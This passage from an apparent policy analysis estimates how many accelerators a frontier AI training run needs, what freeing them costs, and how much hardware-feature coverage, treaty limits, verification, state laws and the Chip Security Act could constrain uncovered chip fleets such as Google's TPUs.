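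The chips for a larger run would therefore come mainly from research. Suppose DeepMind divides its capacity evenly, as OpenAI did, so that research has about 790,000 H100e. If final runs normally use a tenth of that, 710,000 are left for experiments and other work. A run of 435,000 would cut that to 355,000, or half. The disruption might be smaller, because a laboratory does many of its experiments before a final run, to plan it.

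### What it costs to free the chips

The run uses 435,000 H100e for 100 days, or just over 1 billion H100e-hours. Their cost depends on where the laboratory gets them.

| Price basis | Price per H100e-hour | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's own cost for TPUs | under $1 | under $1.0 billion |
| Market rents in August 2025 | $1.30–1.60 | $1.4–1.7 billion |
| Google's rental from SpaceX, October 2026 | about $4.50 | $4.7 billion |

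The first two prices come from Epoch AI. The third follows from a contract under which Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs, equal to about 280,000 H100e if they are Nvidia Blackwells, as Epoch AI presumes. Google owns the world's largest AI fleet but was paying several times its own cost for extra chips, so it probably had little idle capacity. In late 2026, giving chips to a run cost Google closer to the price of replacing them than to what it had paid for them.

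Replacing computing capacity at short notice can reduce a company's profits, as Anthropic's accounts show. Its computing cost $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Sacra's investment research profile, *Anthropic*. About half of that was for short-term capacity, which Anthropic told investors was significantly more expensive than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. Anthropic attributed the change mainly to the short-term capacity and to $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations.

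Taking chips from paying users would cost more than taking them from research. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent less than $3 billion on the computing that served its customers, so each dollar of that computing brought in more than $5. If it withdrew $1.5 billion worth, it could lose about $8 billion in revenue, and perhaps some customers for good. Cutting research loses no revenue at first, which is another reason to expect the chips to come from research.

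Diverting chips from research can also set a company back in a close race. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic's central plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to rivals if that plan fails. For a company that believes this, halving its experiments for three months could do more harm than paying the rent. Serving a finished model also takes chips. Quartz (2026) reports that the analyst Ben Thompson suggested Anthropic may have limited its Mythos model to a few partner companies because it lacked capacity. OpenAI, a competitor, promoted that explanation to its investors, and Anthropic did not confirm it.

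Rijo reports that Anthropic has committed to spend about $121 billion on Google's cloud. If it spends less, it must pay Google the difference, Dina (2026) reports in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, citing Reuters. Google can count on that money as long as it supplies the capacity. Taking the chips back for a Gemini run would put that income at risk and might lead to a claim for breach of contract. Anthropic nevertheless warned investors that its cloud suppliers could put their own computing needs first. Prospectuses list unlikely risks as well as likely ones, so the warning doesn't show that Google could do so freely.

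In the draft that Reuters saw, about 80 per cent of Anthropic's $518 billion in infrastructure commitments were either non-cancellable or payable regardless of usage. Moving rented chips from one job to another therefore adds nothing to the bill, and Anthropic loses only the work the chips would otherwise have done.

New chips are the easiest to assign to one run, since nobody depends on them yet. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 at 2 million H100e, so the 435,000 H100e the run needs would be 22 per cent of that quarter's supply. Some of those chips were for Anthropic, but even half of the shipment would be more than twice what the run needs. Amazon's own chips may have reached 1.9 to 2.7 million H100e by the end of 2026. The run would take 16 to 23 per cent of them, compared with 47 per cent of Amazon's Trainium2s a year earlier.

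Growth makes less difference to the 10^28 FLOP run expected in 2027. If the TPU fleet grew to 9 million H100e by the end of 2026 and DeepMind's capacity grew in proportion, DeepMind would have about 3.7 million. The run would need almost 90 per cent of that for 100 days, which no laboratory would accept, or a third of it for nine months. The 3.7 million estimate may also be too high, because customers outside Google are taking a growing share of TPU production.

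### If a government decides

A government with the legal power to direct private computing could add to a laboratory's chips by taking others from advertising, cloud customers and less urgent research. The relevant amount would then be all the running chips of one design within its reach. Google had about 2.8 million H100e of TPUs in operation at the end of 2025. The 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP run would take 16 per cent of them, or 27 per cent of DeepMind's capacity. A 10^28 FLOP run spread over nine months would take 44 per cent of the operating TPUs, or nearly 80 per cent of DeepMind's capacity.

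Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing used less than half of the world's operating AI capacity at the end of 2025. A government could override contracts and compensate the customers, and a large state could afford the $4.7 billion for the smaller run. It could also accept losses that would ruin a company. But many businesses now depend on rented chips, and a government that cut them off would be held responsible for the damage.

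A government order would make less difference to the chips themselves. The government would still need enough of them at connected sites, and engineers who could make a large run work. Most of those engineers for TPUs work at Google or Anthropic, so the government would probably have to act through those companies. Combining chips from different owners would also add little for Google's or Amazon's chips, since each company already owns nearly all the chips it designed.

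Pooling would matter more for AMD's and Huawei's chips, which have many owners. At 35 per cent utilisation, the 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP run would have taken 35 per cent of all Instinct chips or 61 per cent of all Ascends at the end of 2025. These totals include chips that were not yet running or were located abroad. The Chinese government would have had to stop most other work on Huawei's chips for more than three months.

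## How much coverage would leave no fleet large enough?

A regulator would probably run the comparison in the other direction. It would choose a limit on the size of a training run, then ask how many accelerators could lack a hardware governance feature before one developer could exceed the limit on them. The formula for the number of chips a run needs gives the answer, with the limit in place of the run's size:

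largest safe uncovered fleet = limit in FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds)

In the base case (16-bit arithmetic at 35 per cent utilisation for 100 days), one H100e performs about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, so a fleet of about 33,000 H100e would reach a limit of 10^26 FLOP. That is 0.17 per cent of the 20 million H100e delivered by the end of 2025. If all the uncovered chips were in one fleet, coverage would therefore have to reach 99.83 per cent to keep that fleet within the limit.

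The base case is not cautious enough for this purpose. Low utilisation is a cautious assumption for judging whether a fleet is large enough for a run, but a regulator must assume that an evader's chips run well and for a long time. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, assume 8-bit arithmetic at 50 per cent utilisation, which they call realistic but optimistic. The last two columns of the table use their assumption for a year-long run.

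| Limit (FLOP) | Largest safe fleet, base case | Share of 20 million | Largest safe fleet, capable evader | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 330 H100e | 0.0017% | 32 H100e | 0.00016% |
| 10^25 | 3,300 | 0.017% | 320 | 0.0016% |
| 10^26 | 33,000 | 0.17% | 3,200 | 0.016% |
| 10^27 | 334,000 | 1.7% | 32,000 | 0.16% |
| 1.3 × 10^27 | 435,000 | 2.2% | 42,000 | 0.21% |
| 10^28 | 3.3 million | 17% | 320,000 | 1.6% |

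To stop a run of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, the plausible size for 2026, coverage would have to reach 97.8 per cent in the base case and 99.8 per cent against the capable evader.

Coverage can't be tuned that finely, because a designer either builds the feature into its chips or doesn't. For a 10^26 limit, all five designers would have to adopt it, since even the smallest fleet, Huawei's 0.7 million H100e, is about 20 times what could be left uncovered. If everyone except Huawei adopted it, coverage would be about 97 per cent, slightly too low for the 1.3 × 10^27 limit. That gap would not matter if Huawei's software held utilisation to 15 per cent, because the run would then need more Ascends than existed. For a 10^28 limit, adoption by Nvidia and Google alone would be enough if runs lasted 100 days, but a nine-month run would need only about 1.2 million H100e, roughly the whole Instinct fleet.

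A percentage is also an awkward way to write such a rule, because the stock keeps changing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from January 2026, put the world total at more than 15 million H100e. The 435,000 H100e for the 2026 run are 2.9 per cent of that figure, 2.2 per cent of the later figure of 20 million, and about 1 per cent of the 42 million that the stock may have reached by September 2026.

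Chips already sold make the problem worse. If every designer had put the feature into every chip sold from January 2026, coverage would have reached only about half by September, leaving the 20 million older H100e uncovered. Coverage would pass 90 per cent once the total stock passed 200 million H100e, but most of those 20 million might still be running. A firmware update could add the feature to some older chips, but owners can decline to install it. Scher and colleagues argue for tracking down existing chips because, in their view, risk comes from "the absolute number of unmonitored chips", whatever their share of the total.

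### One holder or many

These figures assume the worst case, in which one developer can use all the remaining chips. Coverage of 90 per cent of 20 million H100e would leave 2 million. In the base case, a single holder could use those to do four runs of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP at once. If five holders had 400,000 each, none could finish such a run in 100 days, but each could in 109, so dividing the chips among a few owners would do little to prevent such runs. With 50 holders of 40,000, each would need about three years, and its model would be out of date by the end.

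Each of those 50 holders could still reach a lower limit of 10^26 FLOP in 84 days with 40,000 H100e. The chips would have to be split among about 500 holders before each one needed more than two years.

An even split is unlikely. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Holders can also transfer chips, and small holders can work together. Scher and Thiergart consider a run on 100,000 H100s divided among 20 data centres. They think a state determined to break an agreement could easily afford it, even if dividing the run raised its cost by 30 per cent. If dividing the 1.3 × 10^27 run took 30 per cent more chips, 15 of the 50 holders could together do it in 100 days.

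### Limits in proposed agreements

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, some of which would prohibit training above a set amount of compute. Scher and colleagues set the limit at 10^24 FLOP, Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues at 10^25, and Anthony Aguirre and a group led by Andrea Miotti both at 10^27. In the base case, the largest safe uncovered fleet is therefore between 330 and 334,000 H100e, depending on which limit governments adopt.

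The strictest of these comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, whose researchers want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at every mental task. Their November 2025 draft has three limits:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Nobody may use more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further, including any model that predates the agreement.
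- Training with more than 10^22 FLOP needs approval from inspectors and stays under their supervision.

Many existing models were trained with far more computing than the top limit, which is a five-hundredth of Grok 4's total. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and because better algorithms will produce more capable models with the same amount of computing.

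The draft also requires countries to move every "covered chip cluster" into a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. A cluster is covered if its speed exceeds 16 H100e or its memory exceeds 1,280 gigabytes, the total for 16 H100s. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together on a job.

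The draft's limits apply no matter who designed the chips. Scher and colleagues' examples of covered clusters include a pod of 32 TPU v6es, Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 and a rack of Nvidia chips. The TPU v6e pod has only about 30 H100e, but at the draft's assumed speed it could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 13 months. One of Google's TPUv7 pods, with 21,500 H100e, could reach 10^24 FLOP in less than two days in the base case and could pass 10^26 in about five months. A treaty with limits this low would fail if it left out TPUs.

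The memory rule is stricter than the speed rule for some chips. A server with eight of AMD's MI300Xs has only 11 H100e, but its 1,536 gigabytes of memory make it a covered cluster, while a server with eight H100s is not covered.

On the draft's assumptions, 16 H100s reach the supervised level of 10^22 FLOP in a week but need two years to reach the prohibited level. They cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would own that many. Setting the threshold at 16 is a compromise. A lower threshold would be safer, and Scher and colleagues say it may have to drop to 8, but they already expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be hard to find.

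The treaty text gives countries 120 days to bring all covered clusters into declared facilities. Under the schedule in an appendix, however, authorities would register clusters above 10,000 H100e on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but would have two years to register the rest. A cluster of 100 H100e can reach 10^24 FLOP in 117 days, so an owner who hid a slightly smaller one could complete about six prohibited runs in those two years.

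Scher and colleagues rely mainly on inspectors and declared sites because they consider current chips too insecure for remote monitoring. Their numbers are still a useful test for hardware features. If the goal is a limit of 10^24 FLOP, 99 per cent coverage is almost as inadequate as 67 per cent.

### What verification can leave unmonitored

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips from being used to break the rules, getting newly made chips into monitored facilities, and finding undeclared chips. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as the limit falls. Monitored chips are no harder to watch when the limit is low, and a handful of factories make nearly all new chips, but a lower limit requires finding smaller hidden sites, which look more like ordinary buildings.

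According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts, or some 10,000 H100e, but may miss smaller ones. An evader would have to split the 435,000 H100e needed for a 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP run across at least 44 sites to keep each one below that size. Four sites would be enough for a 10^26 FLOP run, and a single AMD Helios rack (about 700 H100e) is more than enough for 10^24 FLOP.

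Sales records help, but they leave many chips untraced. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. (These figures match Epoch AI's totals in H100e, so they are probably not chip counts.) Of the other 4.5 million, 1.1 million are in China and 3.4 million belong to a mixture of small known companies and unknown owners. Most of this is surely ordinary business computing, but the untraced amount is ten times what the 1.3 × 10^27 run needs. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists the number of chips that authorities could not quickly locate as an open research question.

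In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) set the more modest goal of ruling out undeclared "large-scale" use, which they define as thousands of high-end chips working for several months under one controlling entity, even if the chips are in many places. In the base case, 5,000 H100s could do 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. They leave smaller uses alone, partly to limit government intrusion, and suggest a practical threshold might be as high as hundreds of thousands of chips. A threshold of 100,000 H100s would permit 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days.

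They also point out that small violations can add up. An evader might combine a hidden site with undeclared computing at monitored ones. Many methods of checking declared chips rely on sampling and estimates, which can't distinguish a small violation from a measurement error. If inspectors could account for only 99 per cent of the work done on 20 million H100e, the missing 1 per cent would be 200,000 H100e, six times what a 10^26 limit allows. That computing would be spread over many owners, so it is much less dangerous than one uncovered fleet of the same size. But for a low limit, even full coverage is not enough unless the feature is very accurate.

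### How growth changes the answer

A fixed limit gets easier to break as fleets grow. Suppose an agreement sets the limit at 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP and one uncovered fleet has 100,000 H100e, less than a quarter of what it needs to reach that limit in a 100-day run. If the fleet triples each year, it will be large enough after 16 months. If it grows fivefold each year, it will be large enough after 11 months. This can happen without coverage falling, because the covered fleets may grow just as fast.

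If the world's stock tripled each year from 20 million H100e, the largest safe fleet's share of it would fall from 2.2 per cent to 0.7 per cent after one year and 0.24 per cent after two. Tripling may be slightly too fast an assumption for the whole industry now, since, according to Epoch AI, quarterly additions are growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. But a single fleet can grow much faster for a while, as Google's did in 2026.

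Better algorithms, which cut the computing needed for a given result about threefold a year, work in the same direction. A limit of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP would have to drop to about 1.4 × 10^26 after two years to keep holding back the same abilities. The largest safe fleet would then be 48,000 H100e, or less than 0.03 per cent of a stock that had grown ninefold. The draft's 16-H100e threshold would have to fall to about two H100e, close to what enthusiasts might have at home. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed about sevenfold by itself. For this reason, the draft would also restrict research on training algorithms, including methods for training across scattered sites.

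A fleet that stops growing soon becomes too small for a frontier run, because the compute required keeps rising. Suppose Google had built the feature into every TPU made after 2025, leaving 3.8 million H100e of older TPUs uncovered. That is 8.7 times what the 2026 run needs. The older TPUs could host a frontier run for almost two more years if the requirement grew threefold a year, or for 16 months if it grew fivefold. If Google could spare only a third of them for one run, those periods would shrink to 12 and 8 months.

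The record size for a data centre has risen quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Google's Papillion site had about 80,000 H100e in August 2024, when it was the largest in the world. By November 2026 Colossus 2 had 18 times as many.

The choice between the two standards depends on the danger a rule is meant to prevent. Scher and Thiergart describe a "performance effect", in which whoever has the most computing power still gets the best models when better algorithms are available to everyone. If governments worry mainly about a rival pulling ahead, the moving frontier is the right standard, and an ageing uncovered fleet matters less each year. If they worry about a model that can help someone make a biological weapon, the right standard is a fixed level of ability, and the old fleet becomes more dangerous as algorithms improve.

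An agreement to halt large runs would also stop compliant developers from advancing the frontier, so an uncovered fleet would no longer fall behind. A run that was unremarkable before the halt could then produce the best model in the world. The reassuring calculation for Google's old TPUs holds only while other developers keep training larger models.

### What partial coverage can still do

A feature can reduce the number of possible frontier runs even if it leaves one fleet large enough for a run. The next table shows how many runs would still be possible, which is the size of each uncovered fleet at the end of 2025 divided by the H100e needed for a 100-day run in the base case, rounded down to whole runs and summed across fleets.

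| Designers that adopt the feature | Coverage | Runs of 10^26 FLOP at once | Runs of 1.3 × 10^27 | Runs of 10^28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 606 | 44 | 5 |
| Nvidia | 67% | 200 | 13 | 1 |
| All except Google | 81% | 113 | 8 | 1 |
| Nvidia and Google | 85% | 87 | 5 | 0 |
| All except Huawei | 97% | 20 | 1 | 0 |

These figures are upper limits because they assume that every chip in a fleet is available and connected, so the proportions are more informative. Nvidia's adoption alone would remove about 70 per cent of the possible runs of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. The remaining 13 runs would depend on chips from four designers, and eight of those runs would need TPUs, most of which Google owns.

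Fewer possible runs usually means fewer developers to watch, which matters more as large runs become common. In 2025 Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would have passed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 (10 in its low scenario, 80 in its high one), and more than 200 by 2030. If developers spread those 30 models across makes of chip in proportion to capacity, a feature on Nvidia's chips would cover about 20 of them. A regulator could then focus its other tools on the owners of the uncovered fleets.

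This reply is weak against someone who thinks a single run could be catastrophic. Scher and colleagues hold that nobody can be allowed to build superintelligence even once, so they would not count a fall from 44 possible runs to one as a success. The reply is stronger if the aim is to slow a race, keep dangerous models from spreading widely, or give governments time to respond. A developer who had to switch from Nvidia's chips to an unfamiliar design would also lose time rewriting and testing software.

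Partial coverage could also restrict the experiments that precede a run. Final training runs accounted for about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. If the same ratio held for FLOP, a developer preparing a run of 1.3 × 10^27 would use about 1.3 × 10^28 on research in total, which would occupy 1.2 million H100e for a year at 35 per cent utilisation. Google's fleet could supply that. It would have taken nearly all of AMD's or Amazon's fleet at the end of 2025, and Huawei's was too small, although each of these three could have hosted the final run by itself.

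How much this helps depends on what the feature does. One that only reports very large runs would let a developer experiment on covered Nvidia chips and then move to an uncovered fleet for the final run. One that required a licence for any use of the chip could also stop the experiments, but it would affect every ordinary customer. A latecomer could also skip many experiments by copying published or stolen methods. Barnett and Scher list as open questions how much algorithmic progress depends on computing power for experiments, and even whether a chip shortage might speed up that progress by pushing researchers towards more efficient methods.

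## Can an uncovered fleet be governed by other means?

When a chip has no hardware governance feature, the law can still bind the company that owns it. Most of the TPUs and Trainium chips that could host a frontier run in 2026 belong to Google or Amazon, and Anthropic is the largest outside user of both. All three companies are American, and their largest sites are easy to find. Epoch AI tracks Google's Pryor site in Oklahoma and Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana building by building. A regulator who wants to know about a run at either site can write to the company or send an inspector.

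Rules for owners are harder to apply to chips that pass through resellers. But Google and Amazon had kept nearly all of their TPUs and Trainiums at the end of 2025, so few of the chips that Epoch AI could not trace to a large known owner can be TPUs or Trainiums. Rules for owners therefore work best on these two fleets, which a feature in Nvidia's chips would not cover.

### Rules that apply to any chip

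California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers who have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and computation on any company's chips counts. A frontier training run on TPUs is far above that threshold.

These developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and the law protects employees who warn of serious dangers. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

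New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same compute threshold. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A similar Illinois law also requires annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

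California and New York impose reporting duties, but neither requires a developer to ask permission before it starts a training run. A developer that publishes its framework and reports incidents on time may train a model of any size on any chips.

The penalties are also small for companies of this size. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million. A run of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, the plausible size for 2026, might cost Google about a thousand times that on its own TPUs. Bad publicity and the risk of stricter laws probably deter Google more than the fine does. The revenue threshold leaves a gap, because a new company could use investors' money to rent a large block of TPUs long before it had $500 million in sales.

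Members of Congress have proposed stronger powers. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar goes further and would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development (Reason, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, 2026). None of the four was law in early December 2026.

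| Rule | Status | Main requirements | Strongest power |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Safety framework, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Fines |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Safety framework, incident reports | Fines |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Blocking a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Approval before release of an advanced model | Refusing approval |
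| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for harm to outsiders | Limiting how fast capabilities grow |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Proposed | No superintelligent AI, pause on advanced development | Prohibition |

Approval before release comes too late to control the training run itself. By then, the developer can use the model internally and a thief can copy it. The SAFE AI Act's limits on capability growth could affect training directly, but most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months. The Sanders and Casar bill would stop the largest runs, whatever chips they used, which also makes it the hardest of the four to pass.

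### Evaluators inside the laboratories

A law that relies on developers' reports needs a way to check them. In 2026, two laboratories voluntarily gave outsiders access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, from October, announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access much like an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

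OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with the research groups METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Anthropic's arrangement is relevant to uncovered fleets because Anthropic trains on both TPUs and Trainiums. Someone who can talk to its engineers and read its internal documents could learn of a large run without any data from the chips. But METR's role is to assess models and safety practices, and it would need a different remit to track computing use. The arrangement is also voluntary, so Anthropic can end it, and neither announcement covers Google, which has the most TPUs.

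Large runs are hard to hide from the people who work on them. The 2026 run would displace most other work at Pryor for 100 days. Hundreds of employees might notice, and California's law protects those who report a serious danger. But a smaller run of 10^26 FLOP would take only 5 per cent of the site, so a busy company could easily pass it off as routine research.

### What the Chip Security Act covers

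The Senate text of the Chip Security Act, the main American bill on chip tracking, defines the products it covers by export classification number rather than by vendor, so it does not single out Nvidia. The main numbers are 3A090 for chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them.

Those numbers depend on performance. Since October 2023 American export regulations have set the main threshold for 3A090 at a "total processing performance" of 4,800, calculated as:

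total processing performance = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × bits per number

An H100 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of about 15,800, so the threshold is only about 0.3 H100e. A TPUv7 scores about 37,000 and a Trainium2 more than 10,000, both well above the threshold. Google's small TPU v5e scores about 3,200, which is below the main threshold, although a separate test for dense chips may still cover it.

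But the Act is an export measure. June 2026 amendment text from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) gives the Commerce Department a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered products that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow reliable checks on whether someone has illegally diverted the product. The requirement doesn't apply to a TPU that goes from the factory to Oklahoma and stays there, or to an Nvidia chip in Memphis.

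A TPU that Google ships to a customer in Europe would need one. A TPU sent to Google's own data centres abroad probably would too, since export law generally applies to shipments between branches of one company. Where a chip goes therefore matters more under the Act than who designed it, and a large fleet of any make can fall outside the Act by remaining in the United States.

The mechanism can also be outside the chip. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections of facilities, attestations by companies and location signals from the chips as ways to comply. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, which counts "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as a mechanism. The Commerce Department would choose the method, and if it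 chose audits, every exported chip could comply with the Act without new hardware features.

Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be unannounced, so an operator could prepare for them. This narrow objection is sound, because an auditor who counts serial numbers on a known date learns whether the chips are in the building that day, but much less about where they were the month before.

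The industry has argued about whether location signals would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Act, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could do it. The representatives put nothing in writing and Nvidia did not comment, so the evidence is one supporter's recollection. His account is consistent with how simple the basic technique is, though.

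The Chip Security Act was not yet law in early December. In November it was one of three chip bills that senators were considering adding to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee and the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on 3 December to attach three export-control bills. The most prominent, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act may well be another of the three, but only the final text of the defence bill will confirm whether it is.

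### Three purposes, three answers

How much an uncovered TPU fleet matters depends on what the chip feature is for.

Google's TPUs in Ohio don't undermine a feature meant to enforce export controls by catching smuggling, however many TPUs there are. Leaving TPUs uncovered would matter only if smugglers could switch to them, and for the 2026 run they would need about twenty complete TPUv7 pods.

TPUs are also less useful to smugglers than H100s. A server with eight H100s runs widely available software in any building with enough power. A TPU system combines hardware, system software, compilers and optical networking, according to Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*). A smuggler would have to steal or rebuild much of that to make a large group of TPUs useful.

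Location checks also cannot detect remote use, whatever the make of chip. If a Chinese company rents chips in Ohio over the internet, the chips stay in Ohio and their location signal looks normal. Only rules for cloud providers, such as a duty to identify large customers, can address this. Location checks are meant to catch smuggling, so they are irrelevant to Huawei's Ascends, which nobody needs to smuggle into China.

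The government may be able to oversee domestic laboratories even if their chips don't report large training runs. If only Nvidia's chips did so, Google could train Gemini without triggering a report, but the government could still require Google to declare the run, admit evaluators or wait for approval. It could also compare Google's declaration with the site's electricity use and Broadcom's chip deliveries.

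The government would lose a record that doesn't depend on the developer's honesty. A meter in the chip could show that a run had passed 10^26 FLOP even if every employee kept quiet. Electricity use is only a rough substitute, because a site that trains one huge model can draw about as much power as one that serves millions of users. Evaluators with access to the software that assigns chips to jobs would learn more. For American laboratories, a law with real inspection powers could largely make up for the missing meter, but current laws don't include such powers.

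**Verifying an agreement between states.** An uncovered TPU fleet defeats this purpose if the feature is the main means of verification. Suppose the United States and China agreed to hold all runs below 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP and relied on meters in Nvidia's chips. Google could have done six runs of that size at once on the TPUs it had running at the end of 2025. China would have only the American government's word that Google had kept to the limit.

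American laws would not reassure China, because Congress could change them and a president could order a secret training run. The United States would have the same problem with Huawei's chips. Each side would most want the feature in the other's home-grown fleet, but would have the least reason to trust it there, because the other side would have designed it.

Inspectors could replace the feature, as in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. But foreign inspectors would have to see enough of the work at Pryor or New Carlisle to tell training from inference, and those buildings hold trade secrets and customers' data. Governments have accepted intrusive inspection of nuclear plants, but it is unclear whether they would accept it for data centres that also serve search engines and banks.

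A government that did want its own fleet covered would find this unusually easy with TPUs, because it could order one company, Google, to build the feature into every new chip. Older TPUs would remain uncovered.

### TPUs outside Google

All of this is easiest while one company holds the fleet, and Google is now selling it. Two pieces of news in late October 2026 suggested how quickly Google could stop being the only holder.

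Oracle and Google have confirmed one of them, announcing on 27 October that TPUs would be available through Oracle's cloud (Oracle, 2026). Deutscher (2026), in *Oracle brings Google’s TPUs to its cloud, adds ChatGPT integrations*, describes this as the first time Google has supplied the chips to another hyperscaler (one of the largest cloud companies). Oracle will start installing them in 2027.

The chips in Oracle's buildings will exchange data over the same dedicated links and optical switches that Google uses, and Oracle's own network will connect them to the rest of the data centre. Oracle should therefore be able to run full pods, which are far more useful for a frontier run than individual chips. EconoTimes' *Google Plans to Bring Its TPU Chips to Oracle Cloud in 2027* (2026) reports that the companies have not disclosed the capacity, so outsiders cannot tell whether Oracle will have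 enough for a frontier run.

OpenAI and Google have not confirmed the other report, that OpenAI plans to buy TPUs. It comes from The Information's *OpenAI, a Longtime Nvidia Customer, Plans to Buy Google’s AI Chips*, which cites one unnamed person. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Plans to Buy Google’s Chips as Part of Its AI Build-Out* (2026) also cites an unnamed person, and says that the final terms are unknown and that both companies declined to comment.

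Later accounts are firmer than this evidence allows. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter article on the TPU business, writes that OpenAI "said" it plans to buy the chips, while the French news site LeMagIT's *L’idée discutable d’OpenAI d’acheter des puces à Google Cloud* (2026) describes a half-confirmation. Parekh does cite one independent piece of evidence, an OpenAI job advertisement for an engineer to lead work on making its frontier models run well on TPUs for both training and inference. A company that wanted TPUs only to serve users would have little need for the training work. The plan is probably real, but its size is unknown.

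Other sales are further along. Alphabet, Google's parent company, booked its first revenue from supplying TPU systems for customers' own premises in the second quarter of 2026, and expects most of the revenue from those contracts in 2027. According to Parekh's summary, Anthropic's prospectus includes $161.2 billion in five-year leases for TPU systems through Broadcom. Kurian says Google has more than 100 significant TPU customers and has agreed to supply Crux AI, an infrastructure company.

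Google's joint venture with the investment firm Blackstone, one of the few deals with a published capacity, expects to bring 500 megawatts into service in 2027. If it matched the computing per megawatt of Anthropic's TPUv7 site at Lake Mariner, it would have about 700,000 H100e. That would be enough for 2.1 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days in the base case (16-bit arithmetic at 35 per cent utilisation). If a fifth of the power went to cooling, it would still have more than the 435,000 H100e that the 2026 run needs.

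So the number of organisations with enough TPUs for such a run could rise from one at the end of 2025 to perhaps five or six by the end of 2027. That is still a small number for the American government to oversee. The likely organisations are all American, and most of the 100 customers rent chips inside Google's cloud. Google would notice a customer renting 190,000 TPUv7s for three months, so the government could also require Google to report such a customer.

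Google can see less of how the chips are used once they are in someone else's data center. Oracle would have to do the reporting for its tenants, and a customer that owned both the data center and the chips would have no landlord to do it.

### Where rules for owners fail

A rule for owners works only if some government is willing and able to enforce it against them. California can enforce a demand for a safety report from Google, but enforcement fails when the federal government itself wants the training run. A president who ordered Google to train a model for the armed forces could classify the project, and Congress could exempt it from state law. METR's staff would then learn of it only if someone with a security clearance told them.

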